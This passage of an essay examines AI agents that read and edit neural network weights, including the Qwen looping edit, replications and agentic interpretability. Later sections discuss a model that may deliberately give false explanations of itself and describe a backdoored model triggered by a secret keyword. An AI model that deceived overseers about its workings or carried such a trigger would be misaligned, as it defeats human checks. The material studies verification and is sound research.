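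or 93% of the whole network. Goedecke used three lines of Python to calculate how strongly the network responds to each cell and drew the result as a heatmap. For Breakout, the "agent" cells that matter form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. He thinks that a smart human researcher could name at least three of the games from such pictures. Astra did the arithmetic without a computer program, which is remarkable, but the reasoning is not beyond people.

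Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute quickly repeated the experiment (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). They found that Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts but did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. It was therefore using the weights and not guessing from the prompt.

A few successes can mislead, however. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got the right answer for three games from a much smaller model. When Goworek and colleagues gave the same model 132 attempts, it was right 38% of the time, which was better than with shuffled weights but too low to rely on.

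They then trained networks on three new games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but thought the player collects moles by stepping on them. In the second, an asteroid falls toward a spaceship and dodges its shots. Astra described the movement well but never noticed that the ship was firing, and called the game Frogger all three times. In the third, the player never leaves the middle row, and Astra inferred in one of three attempts that "up" and "down" must fire shots. In Naur's terms, Astra could relate many weights to places on the board but usually could not say what the network's actions did.

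Meaning is even harder to recover without labels. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that classify images. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of pictures of vehicles and animals. Ahmed reordered the network's ten outputs, which doesn't change what the network has learned. Opus still found the group of four outputs that belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so all four names were wrong. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite photographs for one that recognizes animals, and it interpreted a pattern that responds most to trees as evidence of a frog. These were mostly single attempts, but in each case the model seems to have calculated correctly and then supplied the meaning from familiar data.

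### Editing a language model

The result that drew the most attention was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, and its score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that Takehi and colleagues presented this beside the game experiment as if both used one technique. In fact, Astra had very different help:

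| Task | Weights in the network | Python | Running the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | No | No, but one recorded failure | 0% → 100% success |
| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Partly | 3 of 3 |
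| Improve Qwen at math | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 batches | 7.9% → 48.1% |

Every experiment with a language model used Python, and for the Qwen edit Astra could also test its changes on practice problems.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the MIT team's published logs. Qwen tends to repeat the same few lines without stopping, and 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with useful reasoning and a version that looped. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the internal activity for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *u* in which the activity moves when Qwen loops.

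At the end of each layer's block of neurons is a matrix whose columns, w, are what the neurons add to the activity. Astra changed some of these columns as follows:

w → w − α(u · w)u

u · w measures how strongly a column pushes Qwen toward looping. With α = 1 the push disappears, and with α = 6 a push of 1 becomes a push of 5 in the opposite direction. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 columns in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. Afterwards, only 33% of the answers reached the limit. An edit along a random direction had hardly any effect on the practice problems, so *u* was related to looping.

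Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence and puts this one among the strongest. He also puts the car repair there, because the network failed in all 256 attempts before the repair and succeeded in all 1,024 after it. Naming four games is weaker evidence, as is picking the more flattering model in each of three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Maier praises the release of the complete logs, which made this sorting possible.

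He also stresses that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) add in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem, and that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established way to push a model's activity in a chosen direction.

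Barry could even do most of the job without a language model. Astra took about eight hours to find which columns to change and by how much. A standard optimization method took minutes, changed an eighth as many weights, and worked equally well. When Barry also used a simple repetition detector instead of Astra's texts to find the direction, the score was 47.8%, slightly below the 50.9% he measured for Astra's edit.

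Astra still diagnosed a fault, connected it to particular weights and fixed it, which is a good example of Naur's third ability. But like the engineers who moved Voyager 1's code around a broken chip, it needed to understand the fault, not the purpose of everything nearby. The experiment doesn't show that Astra could explain how Qwen solves a math problem.

Someone with a theory of a system should also know when a request is impossible. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether AI agents could distinguish a skill that a fault was blocking, which an edit might restore, from one the model had never learned. The three Claude models tested did about as well as random guessing. GPT-6.1-sol, which was the best at reading networks, did worse.

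### Letting the model teach

In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a different approach called agentic interpretability, in which people would learn about a model by talking to it instead of examining and recording its internals. The model would track what each person understands and adapt its explanations to improve their understanding of how it works. This resembles the way Naur wanted newcomers to learn, beside someone who has the theory and can answer questions that no document covers.

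But Naur's teacher had helped to design the program, whereas a model did not choose its own weights and may not know how it works. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies defines as rules that a system does not represent explicitly but that still guide its behavior. In one experiment it describes, researchers changed a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, and the model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. Ryle's standard also requires the ability to explain, and a model can have tacit knowledge but describe it badly, just as most people who speak grammatically can't state the rules of grammar.

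A model might also give a false explanation on purpose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on a cooperative model and is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. They also say the approach is hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies help shape the explanation. A learner may be satisfied with the explanation and still have learned very little.

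People need a way to check what the model tells them. They could use its explanation to predict how it will behave on new inputs, and see whether they do better than people who have only seen examples of its behavior. Or they could change the weights that the explanation mentions and see whether the predicted effect follows, as researchers do to test circuit diagrams. Either check would expose a mistake or a lie equally well, provided the tests included a case where the explanation is wrong.

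Goworek and colleagues came closest to such a check in another experiment. Astra had written the weights of a network that plays Breakout. They asked Astra and Opus 5.5 separately to translate the network into Python without running it. Both translations made the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. Both also showed that the network predicts where the ball will land and ignores the bricks, which fits the design Astra had described when writing the weights. An explanation that people can run leaves little room for vagueness. But Astra had built this network like a program, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. Training normally leaves nearly all the weights nonzero, and nobody in this experiment translated such a network.

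Even tens of thousands of tests can miss a rare behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. The chance of catching this with 49,189 random inputs is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^49,189 ≈ 4.8%

Goworek and colleagues looked for a fault like this. They trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever it encountered a secret keyword, then asked Astra to distinguish it from a clean model by reading both models' weights. Astra chose correctly in all ten attempts, but its explanation was wrong. It mistook some rarely used tokens for the keyword, though they had probably been part of the gibberish. It never found the keyword or described what the model would do. Checking only whether Astra had picked the right model would not have revealed that its explanation was wrong.

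Using a second AI system to check the first helps if the two make different mistakes. If both were trained on the same well-known image datasets, as most large models were, they may give the same wrong answer.

### What people still need to understand

If an AI system could pass all these checks for some program, its owners would no longer need anyone who knew every function, but they would still have to know what they want the program to do. An AI system may explain perfectly why the shop's checkout treats a gift card as a payment, and it could look up the tax rules. But if the shop is considering a new card that is partly a gift and partly paid for by the customer, somebody has to decide what the shop is promising. That decision, like the choice between the two login modules, is not in the code until a person makes it and somebody records it.

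People also need to know enough to notice a doubtful answer. Goedecke can reject most of what his agents produce because he knows the main parts of his system and how data moves between them, even where he has not read every line. An owner without that knowledge can judge the output only by whether it passes the tests.

Like staff, AI systems can become unavailable. Goworek and colleagues note that the models they tested belong to companies and may change, so their results apply only to the versions available in November 2026. If a supplier withdraws a model, its successor has to rebuild the theory from the code and whatever notes and logs the program's owner has kept. The owner can check in advance whether this material is good enough by giving it to a different model and asking for a change that the owner's staff already know how to make.
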